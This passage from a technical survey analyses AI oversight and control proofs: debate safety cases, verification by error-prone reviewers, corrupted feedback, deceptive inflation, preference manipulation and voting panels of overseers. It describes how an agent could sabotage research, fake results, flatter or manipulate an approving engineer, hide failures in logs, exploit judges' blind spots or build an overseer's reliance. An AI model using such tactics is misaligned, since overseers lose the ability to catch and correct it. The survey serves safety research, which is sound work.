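The first approach detects only the mistakes that extra effort removes. Suppose the judge is wrong on 5% of questions, and the expert team corrects three-fifths of those mistakes but shares the rest. The comparison then gives an error rate of 3%, and a proof that uses this figure doesn't cover the actual judge, whose error rate is 5%. Developers can use the second approach to find how much error the protocol can tolerate while remaining useful, but it provides no evidence about how much the judge makes.

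Wei Dai also raised a problem with using a broad distribution. Suppose it covers a million questions, all equally likely, and a dispute depends on 600 of them. With ε at 1%, the critic can change 10,000 answers, including all 600 that matter, so the proposer can never win. Restricting the distribution to questions that come up in the debate would solve this, but the judge's error rate would then have to be low on the questions the debaters choose.

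### Human judgement in a safety case

Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, show how debate could support a safety case for an AI agent that does research in an isolated data center. Buhl and colleagues worry that the agent might sabotage the research, for instance by faking results. Their argument makes four main claims:

1. Training has brought the agent close to the best possible play in the debate game.
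2. An agent that plays this well gives correct answers in all but a small fraction of cases.
3. The error rate stays low during use because training continues.
4. The remaining errors are too few to cause an unacceptable outcome.

Buhl and colleagues argue that the agent's answers closely match those of a computation, M, that would explore every argument and counterargument, and that M's answers are mostly true. A theorem about debate can support the first claim. "Good human input", one of the key assumptions, supports the second claim, which requires accurate judges. No debate theorem establishes that the judges are accurate.

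In their plan, an AI model trained to simulate human judgement decides who wins the debate. They therefore need to show that both people's systematic error and the model's systematic departure from people's judgement are limited. These errors can add up. If people are wrong on 2% of questions and the model disagrees with them on 3%, the model may be wrong on as many as 5%.

Buhl and colleagues expect random errors to average out during training, so they focus on systematic ones. They suggest trial debates in fields such as mathematics, where researchers can check the judges' verdicts. But they note that the results may not carry over to fields without known answers, that judges may have biases nobody has noticed, and that it is unclear how low the error rate needs to be. They expect good human input to be one of the hardest parts of the safety case to establish.

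A high error rate would also undermine the fourth claim. Suppose the agent takes 1,000 actions before developers reset it, and successful sabotage requires 50 harmful ones. If each action independently has a 1% chance of being harmful, the agent takes about ten harmful actions, and sabotage is very unlikely. If the agent can place half of its actions in the judge's blind spot, it can take 500 harmful ones. Continued training doesn't correct this, because the same kind of judge supplies the reward.

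Buhl and colleagues limit the argument to settings where a few bad actions can't do much damage. To extend it to more dangerous settings, they suggest that people may make fewer mistakes when a mistake would be more severe. Noisy rationality in the off-switch game involves the same optimistic assumption, which is least likely to hold when harmful work looks routine.

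## Reviewers who make mistakes while checking

In debate proofs, the judge's answers define what is true, but many questions have answers that don't depend on who is checking. Whether two conference sessions overlap, for example, depends on their scheduled times, and an organizer who misreads those times has made a mistake. Zhang and colleagues allow for such mistakes in their protocol for reviewing a language model's claims.

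### The protocol

Suppose a language model generates a schedule for a ten-session conference, along with the claim that the schedule has no conflicts. Before the review starts, the organizer lists everything the claim requires. Each session must fit the availability of its speakers and room, and no two overlapping sessions may share a speaker or a room. The list has 100 requirements, one for each session and two for each of the 45 pairs of sessions.

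The review then proceeds in rounds:

1. The organizer draws one requirement at random and asks the model for the relevant entries.
2. She compares the entries with the original records.
3. If the check fails, she rejects the claim.
4. If it passes, she adds to a running total of evidence, and accepts the claim once the total reaches a threshold fixed in advance.
5. If she runs out of rounds first, she rejects the claim.

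For example, she might draw the requirement that Lee's two sessions don't overlap. If Lee's keynote runs from 10:00 to 10:30 but the panel begins at 10:15, the check fails regardless of the model's response. She may also ask the model to explain an entry, which uses up a round but adds no evidence, however convincing the explanation.

The guarantee depends on q, an upper bound on the chance that a correctly run check passes a false claim, and c, a lower bound on the chance that the person runs a check correctly. If only one of the 100 requirements fails, a random draw misses it 99% of the time, so q is 0.99.

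To catch a false claim, the reviewer has to run the check correctly and the check has to expose the error. Both happen with probability at least c(1 − q), so a false claim passes with probability at most 1 − c(1 − q). With q = 0.5 and c = 0.9, this upper bound is 0.55.

### Why a false claim rarely gets through

The evidence starts at 1. Each passed check divides it by 1 − c(1 − q), and a failed check sets it to zero. To keep the chance of accepting a false claim below δ, the organizer accepts the claim only when the evidence reaches 1/δ, which is 20 for a 5% target.

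The proof has three steps:

1. If the claim is false, each check passes with probability at most 1 − c(1 − q), whatever happened in earlier rounds.
2. A pass divides the evidence by this same number, and a failure wipes it out. The expected evidence after the next check is therefore no higher than the evidence now. A quantity with this property is called a supermartingale.
3. Ville's inequality states that a supermartingale that starts at 1 and never goes negative has at most a δ chance of ever reaching 1/δ.

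A gambler who starts with $1 and plays only fair or unfavorable games is in the same position. The chance of ever reaching $20 is at most 5%. If it were higher, the gambler could stop at $20 and come out ahead on average, which is impossible in such games.

The guarantee doesn't require the rounds to be independent, and it holds even if the model adapts its answers to everything the organizer has asked. But it covers only one review of one fixed claim. If the model can resubmit a false claim after each rejection, and each review has a 5% chance of accepting it, the claim is more likely than not to be accepted within 14 attempts.

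### What extra checks do to true claims

The person accepts a true claim only if it passes every check. Let a be a lower bound on the chance that an honest model gives an adequate answer, meaning one that would pass if the person ran the check correctly. If reaching the threshold takes K passes, and a and c are the same in every round, the person accepts a true claim with probability at least (ac)^K.

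Suppose that q is 0.5, the target for false acceptance is 5%, and the model always answers adequately (a = 1). With c = 0.9, five passes bring the evidence to 19.9, just short of the required 20, so the person needs a sixth. The chance that she runs all six checks correctly is 0.9^6, or about 53%.

| Chance of running a check correctly (c) | Passes needed | Guaranteed acceptance of a true claim |
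|---|---|---|
| 80% | 6 | 26% |
| 90% | 6 | 53% |
| 95% | 5 | 77% |
| 99% | 5 | 95% |
| 100% | 5 | 100% |

The reviewer's reliability, c, hardly changes the number of checks, but it greatly affects how often she accepts true claims. c has to be about 98% to guarantee that she also accepts at least 90% of them. If c is lower, extra rounds only make her accept fewer true claims.

This trade-off comes from allowing the person to make mistakes. *Human-LLM Deliberation as an Interactive Zero-knowledge Proof Protocol* (Zhang and Sedoc, 2025) assumed an idealized "Effective Verifier". According to *Trust but Verify* (Sedoc, Zhang and Foster, 2026), both error rates shrink under guarantees of that kind as the conversation gets longer.

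The 53% is a worst case because it assumes that every mistaken check on a true claim ends in rejection. The soundness bound assumes that every mistaken check on a false claim ends in a pass. Real reviewers may make mostly one kind of mistake. A careless organizer who approves one check in ten without looking properly never rejects a sound schedule. An overanxious one who finds imaginary conflicts in one check in ten lets a false claim pass only 45% of the time, so four passes would be enough for her. Knowing which mistakes a reviewer makes could therefore shorten the review or improve the guarantee for true claims.

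The conference schedule is a much harder case because q is 0.99. With c = 0.9, the organizer needs 332 rounds, and the chance that she runs them all correctly is practically zero. If she spends four-fifths of her rounds following up on suspicious entries and draws at random only in the rest, she needs 1,663, because the proof counts only the random draws toward catching an error. If she has time for only 20 rounds, she rejects every schedule, good or bad, which keeps the protocol sound but makes it useless.

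She would do better to check the whole list once. If c is 0.999, her chance of missing a lone conflict is at most 0.1%, and her chance of accepting a sound schedule is at least 90%. With the same c, random draws would take 299 checks, and her guaranteed chance of accepting a sound schedule would fall to 74%. Random checks work best when a false claim is wrong in many places, which is also why some debate protocols reject arguments that a single wrong answer would overturn.

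### Several small checks or one large one

A well-designed test can often expose a single error. Suppose the model gives a matrix P as the product of M and N. Freivalds' check, published in 1977, picks a random list t of zeros and ones and compares M(Nt) with Pt. If an entry of P is wrong, switching the number in t that multiplies it between 0 and 1 changes the difference between the two results, so they can agree for at most one of the two values. The check therefore exposes a wrong product at least half the time, and q is 0.5.

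The alternative is to multiply the matrices in full. This check is exact, so its q is zero, but its chance of passing a false claim can still be as high as 1 − c. If a person gets the long multiplication right 94% of the time, that chance can be as high as 6%, so they can't guarantee a 5% error rate.

Zhang and colleagues model c as

c = f × e^(−load/r).

The load is the amount of material a person has to read and keep in mind. The factor f rises with effort and expertise, and r rises with expertise, so the same load impairs an expert less. Fatigue is represented mainly by the limit on the number of rounds, though a modeller can also lower c in later rounds. Splitting a review reduces the load of each check but spreads the person's effort over more checks.

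In their example, the matrices are 20 × 20, the person has 120 units of effort, and the targets are at most 5% false acceptance and at least 90% true acceptance:

| | One full multiplication | Five Freivalds checks |
|---|---|---|
| Highest chance of accepting a false product | 6.2% | 3.3% |
| Lowest chance of accepting a true product | 93.8% | 91.1% |
| Meets both targets | No | Yes |

The small checks work only if each is easy enough for the person to run correctly about 98.9% of the time, compared with 95% for the full multiplication. The number of checks must be exactly five, because four leave a 6.5% chance of false acceptance and six bring true acceptance below 90%.

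The result depends heavily on numbers that Zhang and colleagues chose for illustration. They point out that the full multiplication would also meet both targets, with 3.4% and 96.6%, if its load were halved. The result also depends on the effort budget. In their formula, effort stops helping at about 23 units per check, and each small check gets 24, so splitting the budget does no harm. With 100 units instead of 120, the five checks would guarantee only 88.8% true acceptance, and neither method would meet both targets. The example shows that small checks can have an advantage, but whether real reviewers would benefit depends on how much easier they find the small checks.

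*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* applies a similar condition to oversight in general, arguing that splitting a task is useful as long as people can judge each part more accurately than the whole. It warns that some parts will remain hard, such as deciding how much one experiment reveals about whether a new model is scheming against its developers. Experts may disagree about the right answer to such a question, so nobody can calculate q for it. Zhang and colleagues' theorems cover only claims that are definitely true or false.

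### Simulations without people

Zhang and colleagues also report simulations, but no people took part. One language model answered a multiple-choice question and defended its answer, and a second model accepted it, rejected it or challenged the weakest point. The questions came from GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions, and from Humanity's Last Exam, a harder test across many subjects. The table shows how often the second model accepted the first answer without any change to it:

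| Answering model / checking model | Test | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 / Claude Haiku 4.5 | GPQA | 15% | 67% |
| GPT-5.4 / GPT-5.4-mini | GPQA | 4% | 54% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro / Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | GPQA | 3 of 8 | 57% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 / Claude Haiku 4.5 | Humanity's Last Exam | 32% | 25% |
| GPT-5.5 / Gemini 3.1 Pro | Humanity's Last Exam | 37% | 73% |

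On the harder test, Haiku accepted wrong answers at least as readily as right ones, though the difference could be due to chance. Zhang and colleagues suggest that Haiku may have lacked the knowledge to check difficult claims.

Sonnet was also told to defend a wrong answer to every GPQA question. Haiku accepted 6% of these answers, or 9% when Sonnet was told that it was facing a smaller model and should keep up a convincing defense. Both rates are lower than the 15% for Sonnet's honest mistakes, probably because honest mistakes cluster on the hard questions, while these wrong answers covered the easy ones too.

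These simulations don't estimate q or c. The checking model chose its own challenges, ran no prescribed checks and didn't total the evidence. Sedoc and colleagues ran most of the simulations and say that the formal guarantees don't apply to them.

### An early experiment with people

Ought's *What we do and why* (October 2019) described tests in which a judge tried to tell an honest expert from a malicious one using small sub-questions. Ought had not yet shown that this worked reliably.

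A few months later, Ought (2020) tested a simpler version on 49 claims about film reviews by Roger Ebert. An expert who had read the review broke the argument for each claim into about four steps, and a second expert picked out quotes against each step. At least four people judged each step without seeing the other steps. As in the protocol above, one weak step was enough to reject the claim.

With the most favorable settings, the method accepted 10 of 24 true claims and 1 of 25 false ones. A reviewer who ran each of four checks correctly about 80% of the time could guarantee accepting roughly the same share of true claims. But Ought picked these settings after seeing the results. With other reasonable settings, the method accepted 9 false claims and rejected 12 true ones. People disagreed so widely about individual steps that the outcome depended on how Ought combined their answers.

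The mistakes also had different causes. In eight of the twelve wrong rejections, the experts contributed by choosing poor claims or building poor arguments, which would lower a rather than c in the later model. In eight of the nine wrong acceptances, the judges failed to notice that key evidence was missing. The experiment had no equivalent of q, because nothing ensured that a false claim would contain a step that a careful judge would reject.

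### Reliability after every conversation

The soundness proof requires c to hold after every possible conversation, including ones the AI has steered, so a good average isn't enough. Suppose that in one review out of ten, the AI wins the organizer's trust at the start and she approves everything without checking, while in the other nine she makes no mistakes. She runs 90% of checks correctly on average. With q = 0.5 and six passes, a false claim gets through 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5^6 = 11.4% of the time, more than twice the 5% target. The proof doesn't apply because, once she has skipped one check, her chance of running the next one correctly is zero.

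A moderate drop in reliability does less damage if it affects each round separately. Suppose the designers believe c is 0.99 and require five passes, but the model's confusing answers lower c to 0.8. A false claim then gets through at most 0.6^5 = 7.8% of the time. With a single exact check, the same drop would raise the limit from 1% to 20%.

A model can lower c without lying, and Zhang and colleagues note that the bound must also cover answers that are accurate but hard to check. In *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, Lim, Shin and Hong (2026) asked 50 people to find errors in a language model's reasoning, presented in several formats. People located the error in 95.5% of faulty arguments written as plain steps, but in only 57.1% of those that began with a plan. When the argument was split into sub-problems, they found 90.5% of the errors but also saw errors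 in 20.8% of the correct arguments, compared with 7.7% for plain steps. Each figure rests on fewer than 50 judgements. Still, at that rate of false alarms, a protocol that rejects a claim after one failed check would reject many correct claims.

Training can also make a model's solutions harder for people to check. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) gave people 45 seconds to judge solutions to grade-school math problems. People became slower and less accurate when the model had been trained only to get the right answer, with no reward for deceiving anyone. When the researchers instead trained a model to write wrong solutions that would fool a small checking model, people also got worse at spotting the errors as training went on, though the researchers warn that this pilot study may have been flawed. The same model also learned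 to write correct solutions that convinced the checker, and people judged those more accurately over time.

Better displays may help reviewers make fewer mistakes. In *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces* (2025), people were more accurate with interactive formats for most types of error, though the differences for individual types were not statistically significant. But a display also gives the AI a chance to persuade reviewers. The 200 or more participants in *When AI Persuades* (2026) trusted misleading explanations almost as much as sound ones.

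Designers can limit this risk by restricting what the AI may write. In the conference example, the model could return only the numbers of the relevant entries, and the organizer's software could show those entries side by side. She would then see the same layout in every round, so c would have to hold over far fewer kinds of conversation.

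## Overseers who can be manipulated

An engineer who approves an agent's database commands usually needs an explanation of them, unlike an organizer who can check a conference schedule from a list of entry numbers. The explanation can change how often the engineer makes mistakes. Suppose the agent can describe an unsafe command in 1,000 ways, and she wrongly approves the command 5% of the time with 999 of the descriptions and every time with the other one. An agent that picks descriptions at random gets 5.1% of its unsafe commands approved, while an agent that finds and uses that one description gets all of them approved.

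Designers can measure a noisy overseer's error rate and include it in a proof, but if an overseer can be manipulated, her error rate depends on the system she is supposed to correct.

Manipulation changes the engineer's response in a way that her own aims would not support. Other influence can help her, as when the agent truthfully tells her that a table is a test copy and she then approves its deletion. The general corrector K(b | s, a, h, m) doesn't distinguish manipulation from helpful influence, because in both cases a message m changes what she does.

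Most evidence on the persuasiveness of AI systems concerns average effects. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), one study suggests that persuasiveness rises by about 1.8 percentage points for each tenfold increase in training compute. At that rate, a thousandfold increase would add 5.4 points. A worst-case proof needs a limit on the persuasiveness of the most effective message, which may be far above the average. The report also warns that training on human feedback may reward models for manipulating users.

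### A message that always works

Suppose that in every situation, and for every command, the agent can send some message that makes the engineer approve. A supervised agent can then copy any unsupervised agent by proposing the same commands and sending the message that gets each one approved. The same commands run, with the same chance of harm. So the worst supervised agent is at least as dangerous as the worst unsupervised one, and a guarantee that covers every agent policy is no stronger with the engineer than without her.

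The result changes little if the message sometimes fails. If the best message works 90% of the time, even after a refusal, an agent that tries twice gets an unsafe command approved with probability 99%.

The argument doesn't predict that real agents will manipulate people. It shows that a proof that relies on the human has to deny at least one of its premises:

| Premise | Remedy that denies it | What the remedy has to assume |
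|---|---|---|
| The agent may send the winning message | Remove the incentive to influence her | Training produced the intended agent, and accidental influence is harmless |
| The message affects her judgement of the action it promotes | Separate feedback from the action it judges | The influence does not favor one action over another |
| A winning message exists in every situation | Cap the influence, or limit an adversary to a fixed share of answers, as Irving's debate model does | Something outside the agent's control enforces the limit |
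| One person's approval is enough | Have several overseers vote | No single message sways too many of them |

### Corrupted feedback

*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) studies whether an agent can learn the right goal from feedback that may be wrong in some states. It extends a Markov decision process with a corruption function, which turns each state's true reward (between 0 and 1) into the reward that the agent observes. The function can represent a broken sensor, a software bug or a deceived supervisor.

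Regret here is the true reward the best policy would have earned minus the true reward the agent earns. The paper's no-free-lunch theorem shows that if any true reward function and any corruption function are possible, every policy's worst-case regret is at least half that of the worst policy.

The proof pairs each possible world with one in which the true rewards are reversed. Suppose an agent spends each of 100 nights on either careful repairs or quick patches, and the engineer scores every patch 1 and every repair 0. In one world her scores are accurate, and in the other the work has misled her and every score is backwards. The agent sees the same scores in both worlds, so it behaves the same way in both. If it makes patches on n nights, it earns n in the first world and 100 − n in the second. It therefore earns 50 or less in at least one world, where the best policy for that world would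 earn 100.

Limiting the corruption doesn't solve the problem by itself. Everitt and colleagues construct environments in which at most two states are corrupt, high rewards are common and the agent can never get trapped. With 100 states at risk, both an ordinary learner and an agent that treats observed rewards only as evidence about the true ones can still lose 0.99 per step in the long run. The state that looks best may be corrupt, and the agent learns about each state only while it is there, so it gets no evidence that the reward is false.

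A partial remedy is to make the agent less selective. If 1,000 states look good and ten of them are corrupt, an agent that chooses among them at random ends up in a corrupt one 1% of the time, while an agent that always picks the highest-scoring state may end up in a corrupt one every time.

Evidence about a state gathered from elsewhere helps more. It could come from watching a supervisor, from stories that convey human values, or from occasional careful evaluations. Everitt and colleagues prove that when at most q states are corrupt, the agent can learn every true reward if it can observe each one either from a state known to be safe or from more than 2q states. With q = 2, five states are enough, because at least three of them give the true reward.

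For the engineer, a viewpoint could be the conversation she had just before giving a score. An evaluation by a colleague who has never dealt with the agent might count as a safe viewpoint. But the theorem assumes that corruption depends only on where the agent makes the observation, not on what is being judged. If the engineer and her colleague both misunderstand a certain kind of command, every viewpoint gives the same wrong answer. Everitt and colleagues find the assumption plausible for faulty sensors but suggest analyzing human irrationality under other assumptions.

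The theorem guarantees only that the agent eventually learns the true rewards. While learning, it may visit the states where people misjudge it, and the proof assumes that every mistake along the way is reversible.

### Judging one action while taking another

Training on approval can use the same idea. *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) proposes a method in which the agent draws two actions independently from its policy at each step. It carries out one, asks the supervisor about the other, and learns only from her answer.

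Suppose the agent can either repair a table, which deserves a score of 1, or flatter the engineer, which deserves 0. Flattery raises the next score she gives by 5, whichever action she is scoring. In ordinary training, she scores the action the agent just took, so flattery gets 5, a repair gets 1, and the agent learns to flatter. Now suppose the action the agent takes and the action she scores are drawn independently, each with an equal chance of being a repair or flattery. Flattery then adds 2.5 on average to both scores, so repairs get 3.5 and flattery gets 2.5. The difference is 1, the same as between the deserved scores, so the agent learns to repair.

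Uesato and colleagues prove that corrupted feedback produces the same average update as honest feedback if the corruption adds the same amount to every answer. They acknowledge that many realistic kinds of corruption don't meet this condition. If flattery raises only the engineer's opinion of flattery, and the agent flatters with probability p, then flattery scores 5p on average and beats a repair once p exceeds 20%. Training would then discourage flattery while it is rare but reinforce it once it is common.

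In a simulated 3D environment, ordinary learners tampered with their feedback, while agents trained with this method avoided tampering and still performed well. A program that judged actions accurately provided the approval in these tests, so the results don't show how the method works with human supervisors.

An engineer who approves commands before they run has some of the same protection, because a command's effects come too late to influence her decision about it. But earlier commands can influence that decision, and so can the explanation that comes with the proposed command.

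### What the overseer cannot see

Feedback can reward misleading behavior even if nothing distorts the scores, because people score what they think happened. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, model an evaluator who sees only part of an agent's work and forms a belief about the rest. They compare her estimate of each run's value with its true value, and define two failures relative to a reference policy:

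- **Deceptive inflation:** the agent's work looks better to her than the reference policy's, and she overestimates it by more on average.
- **Overjustification:** she underestimates the agent's work by less on average, but its true value is lower.

Suppose a database migration is worth 10 if it succeeds and −5 if it fails, with equal probability. The engineer sees only a log. If the log is complete, she correctly values the migration at 2.5 on average. If the log leaves out failures, the damage takes longer to find, so each failure is worth −6 and the true average falls to 2.

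When the log doesn't mention the migration, she thinks there is a 50% chance that it failed and a 50% chance that the agent never attempted it, an outcome worth 0. She therefore values such a log at −3, and the incomplete log appears to be worth (10 − 3)/2 = 3.5 on average. Training on her scores favors the incomplete log, although it is worse. This is deceptive inflation, with an average overestimate of 1.5.

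More suspicion would help here, because the complete log would look better if she thought a silent log meant failure more than about 83% of the time. But suspicion can cause overjustification. Suppose a routine cleanup is worth 5 and normally leaves no trace in the log. If she thinks there is only a 40% chance that the agent did it, she values it at 2. A long report would prove that the agent did the work, but reading it takes time worth 2, which leaves a true value of 3. The agent learns to write the report because 3 looks better than 2, and she loses 2 compared with the silent cleanup.

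Lang and colleagues consider the case where what happens fully determines what the evaluator sees. They prove that a policy that looks best to her but isn't truly best must show at least one of these two failures relative to any truly best policy that doesn't also look best to her.

Designers who know what the overseer believes when she sees each log can use those beliefs to interpret her scores. A learner that did this found the best behavior in three of four small simulations, while ordinary training found it in none. Lang and colleagues attribute one of the three successes to luck, because the scores in that simulation did not contain enough information to identify the best behavior.

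Describing a person's beliefs about every step of a long task is unrealistic. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) instead models her beliefs about a few features that matter to her. It cites an early experiment in which people watched a video and thought a robot hand was grasping a ball when the hand was only in front of the ball. A system that modeled this mistake could infer that people were giving good scores for grasping the ball.

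The method has to work out the value of each feature separately. If the engineer always believes that fast work is also correct, a score of 6 could mean 5 for speed and 1 for correctness, or the reverse. Lang and Forré prove that this ambiguity disappears if her beliefs vary enough to cover the combinations of features that can occur. They suggest using large AI models to build the belief model, but haven't tested this. A safety proof based on this method would also need the belief model to stay accurate while the agent's messages change what she believes.

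### When the standard itself moves

An agent might also change what the overseer wants. Her later approval may then be sincere and well informed, and it is no longer clear what counts as an error.

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, give the example of a recommender system that can turn a user, Bob, into a conspiracy theorist. At first Bob rates being shown conspiracy theories at −100. Once he becomes a conspiracy theorist, he rates it at +100. After three steps the total is +100, so a system that adds up his ratings as he gives them does best by converting him.

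Judging everything by Bob's initial preferences would prevent this. But if he already believed in conspiracy theories when the system learned his preferences, the system would keep him that way, even if he later came to object. Carroll and colleagues compare eight possible standards and find a weakness in each:

| Whose evaluation counts | How the standard can fail |
|---|---|
| The person at each moment | Rewards making them easier to please |
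| The person at the end | Ignores every earlier objection |
| The person at the start | Locks in old preferences and may leave them unhappy later |
| The person they would have become without the AI | Gives up on helping them improve on that, and can still reward influence |
| The person at each moment, with no influence allowed on their preferences | May rule out almost everything useful |
| The person now, ignoring the future | Still rewards influence that pays off immediately |
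| One version of the person, chosen as correct | Someone has to choose it |
| Every version, each of which must prefer the AI's behavior to inaction | Often permits only inaction |

The mathematics doesn't determine which standard is right. Carroll and colleagues point out that the same numbers can describe a case where the influence seems desirable, such as a teacher winning over a reluctant student.

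If Safe(s) depends on what the engineer currently values, an agent can enlarge the safe set by changing her values. Once it persuades her to stop caring about backups, a corrector that allows a backup to be deleted still meets the definition of a projection. A proof can avoid this by fixing one standard of safety in advance, but that standard's weaknesses then carry over to the proof.

*Constructive Alignment* (2026) proposes a limit on how much a system may change a person's preferences, in a single step and over a whole period. Suppose the engineer approves 5% of unsafe commands, and the limit allows that rate to rise by five percentage points in total. A proof could then use an approval rate of 10% for unsafe commands. Designers would still have to measure the change and choose a baseline, such as minimal intervention or a human tutor, depending on the setting.

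### Removing the incentive

Giving an agent a benevolent goal may not stop it from influencing its overseers. *The Veto Variable* considers an agent that is sure of its goal and sees no value in correction. If the goal is total human welfare, harming everyone would defeat it, but influencing the few people who can override the agent would reduce total welfare very little. With ten overseers in a population of a million, even destroying the welfare of all ten would lower the total by about one part in 100,000. The argument doesn't apply to an agent that expects correction to be useful, such as one that is unsure of its goal.

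Designers can instead change what training rewards. In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) call a part of the world, such as a person's beliefs, "delicate" if it is easy to manipulate and hard to specify a reward for. Their method scores each action as if the delicate part were what it would have been under a default action.

Suppose the engineer approves 50% of the agent's proposals after a plain report and 90% after a glowing one. If the plain report is the default, the method scores both kinds of report as if she approved 50% of proposals, so the agent gains nothing from swaying her. But if glowing reports are quicker to write, the agent may write them anyway, and she will still approve 90% of its proposals.

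Farquhar and colleagues therefore also require the delicate part to be stable, meaning that unintended influence is unlikely to do harm. They compare it to a puzzle box that opens under the right pressure but survives random fumbling. The scores require a causal model of how the agent's actions affect her beliefs, which experiments alone can't supply for effects that take more than one step.

A more recent approach is to make the agent short-sighted. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) trains an agent to maximize only the reward for its current action, which includes an overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be later. The paper proves that the agent then has no incentive to control future states or future approval. In one experiment, a language model wrote tests for a program and then the program itself. Ordinary training led to high measured scores but poor programs.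 The programs were better with MONA, even though the measured scores were lower.

The agent still has an incentive to make its current action look good to the person judging it. It also can't learn good plans that the overseer doesn't understand. Short-sightedness can even encourage some influence, as Carroll and colleagues show with clickbait, which gets attention now but loses the reader's trust later.

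Removing the incentive to influence an overseer doesn't give the agent a reason to inform her. Carey and Everitt note this gap in methods that make an agent indifferent to shutdown instructions. Their own condition, which requires a vigilant human, also permits some manipulation if the agent does enough good at the same time. For example, an agent might cure cancer while manipulating people into giving it more computing power.

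A proof that relies on incentives also no longer covers every possible agent, only those that respond to their training as intended. A trained agent may have picked up other aims.

### Influence that builds up

A limit on influence can work whatever the agent's aims, but a single measurement before deployment isn't enough to establish one. Oberman (2026), in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, models an advisor that can act only through a person who sometimes follows its advice. The share of her behavior that follows the advice, ε, changes from round to round:

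next ε = (1 − δ)ε + η(1 − ε).

Here η measures how much a message builds reliance, and δ measures how quickly reliance fades. With η at 0.1, an overseer who at first follows the advice 10% of the time will follow it 69% of the time after ten rounds if δ is 0. If δ is 0.05, her reliance eventually levels off at 67%.

An advisor rewarded for the overseer's approval may benefit from building her reliance, depending on how long the relationship lasts. In one of Oberman's examples, the best strategy never builds reliance in sessions of 15 rounds but does in sessions of 16, so a 15-round test would not reveal this. Checking how much each message changes her decision isn't enough either, because her reliance can grow even when the advice matches what she would have done without it.

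Oberman finds that a cap set from outside the relationship limits how much control the overseer loses, and that resetting the advisor's memory often enough removes its incentive to build reliance. Neither measure restores control the overseer has already lost.

The cap on the advisor's influence has to be tight. If the advisor can redirect at most a share ε of the overseer's behavior at each step, and each step is worth between 0 and 1, a standard bound limits the total change in value to ε/(1 − γ)², where γ is the discount factor. With γ = 0.99, a cap of 0.1% limits the change to 10 out of a possible 100. A cap of 1% gives a bound of 100, which rules nothing out. The model covers how often the overseer follows advice, but not changes in what she wants.

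Designers can also restrict the content of messages. A truthfulness rule, like the truthfulness utility in Nayebi's proof, still lets the agent choose which truths to tell. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026) similarly find in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* that a correct verdict in a debate does not limit what else the transcript conveys.

### Several overseers

Suppose n overseers vote on each command, and f of them are compromised, meaning that the agent controls their votes. If the others never make mistakes, the majority is right whenever n is greater than 2f. A panel of five can therefore tolerate two compromised overseers, but not three. Everitt and colleagues derive the same rule for corrupted rewards, with viewpoints in place of overseers.

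Ordinary mistakes leave less room for compromised members. The table assumes that two overseers are compromised and that each of the others independently catches 95% of unsafe commands:

| Overseers | Correct votes needed from the others | Unsafe commands stopped |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3 of 2 | None |
| 5 | 3 of 3 | 85.7% |
| 7 | 4 of 5 | 97.7% |
| 9 | 5 of 7 | 99.6% |

The panel of five meets the rule but performs worse than a single uncompromised overseer, because all three of its uncompromised members have to be right.

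If a proof only has to rule out missed stops, the panel could require unanimous approval instead. One uncompromised overseer who notices the danger is then enough to stop a command, so n only has to exceed f. With five overseers, two of them compromised, the panel would stop 99.99% of unsafe commands. But if each overseer wrongly rejects 5% of good commands, an uncompromised panel of five would block about 23% of them. A compromised member could also block every command if that suited the agent.

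Both rules fail if one message sways everyone, because f then equals n. Suppose a message has a 10% chance of swaying each of five overseers. It sways a majority less than 1% of the time if the chances are independent, but it sways all five 10% of the time if they all react alike. An agent that can learn which messages work would use those every time.

AI overseers that share the same weights may be especially likely to react alike. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* points out that AI systems may help build the monitors and logs that people later use to oversee AI. Panel members who all rely on the same log could be misled together, even if no message reaches them directly.

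## Measuring human error and choosing a model

A proof can assume that an engineer misses 5% or 0.1% of unsafe commands, but someone has to measure the actual rate. *AI alignment is a human problem*, by Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, argues that alignment depends on human judgement at every stage, from curating training data to overseeing finished systems, and that researchers have barely examined how good this judgement is.

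### How many trials a low rate takes

The most direct method is to plant unsafe commands among those the engineer reviews and count how many she misses. If her miss rate is p, she catches all n planted commands with probability (1 − p)^n. To show with 95% confidence that p is below 0.1%, the test must be long enough that someone with a miss rate of exactly 0.1% would catch every planted command at most 5% of the time. This requires 0.999^n ≤ 0.05, so n must be at least 2,995.

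Showing with 95% confidence that a human corrector's miss rate is at most 0.1% takes about 3,000 trials without a miss, or about 4,700 with one miss. A corrector with a true miss rate of 0.05%, half the allowed rate, has only a 22% chance of completing 3,000 trials without a miss. Showing a miss rate of at most one in 100,000 would take about 300,000 error-free trials.

Tests with few items support much weaker claims. In *We Fixed the Scorer First* (2026), a study of AI code review, a second model rechecked 40 decisions and agreed with all of them, but the 95% upper bound on the disagreement rate is still about 7%.

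At two minutes per command, 3,000 unsafe commands take 100 hours to review. But an engineer who sees only unsafe commands will soon learn to reject everything, so the test must include safe ones too. If one command in 100 is unsafe, the test takes 10,000 hours, or about five years of full-time work. At a more realistic one in 10,000, it takes 500 years. UK AISI lists staying attentive when nearly everything is fine as an open problem for human auditing. Reviewers may therefore be more alert in a test with many unsafe commands than they will be on the job.

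A company could split the trials among 100 engineers, giving each one 30. If nobody missed anything, the results would support a low average miss rate for the group. But for any one engineer, 30 trials without a miss rule out only miss rates above about 9.5%.

### Two reviewers with the same blind spots

Adding a second reviewer seems easier than proving that one is nearly perfect. If two reviewers each miss 5% of unsafe commands and their misses are independent, both miss the same command 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25% of the time. If their misses have a correlation of ρ, the joint rate is

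p² + ρp(1 − p).

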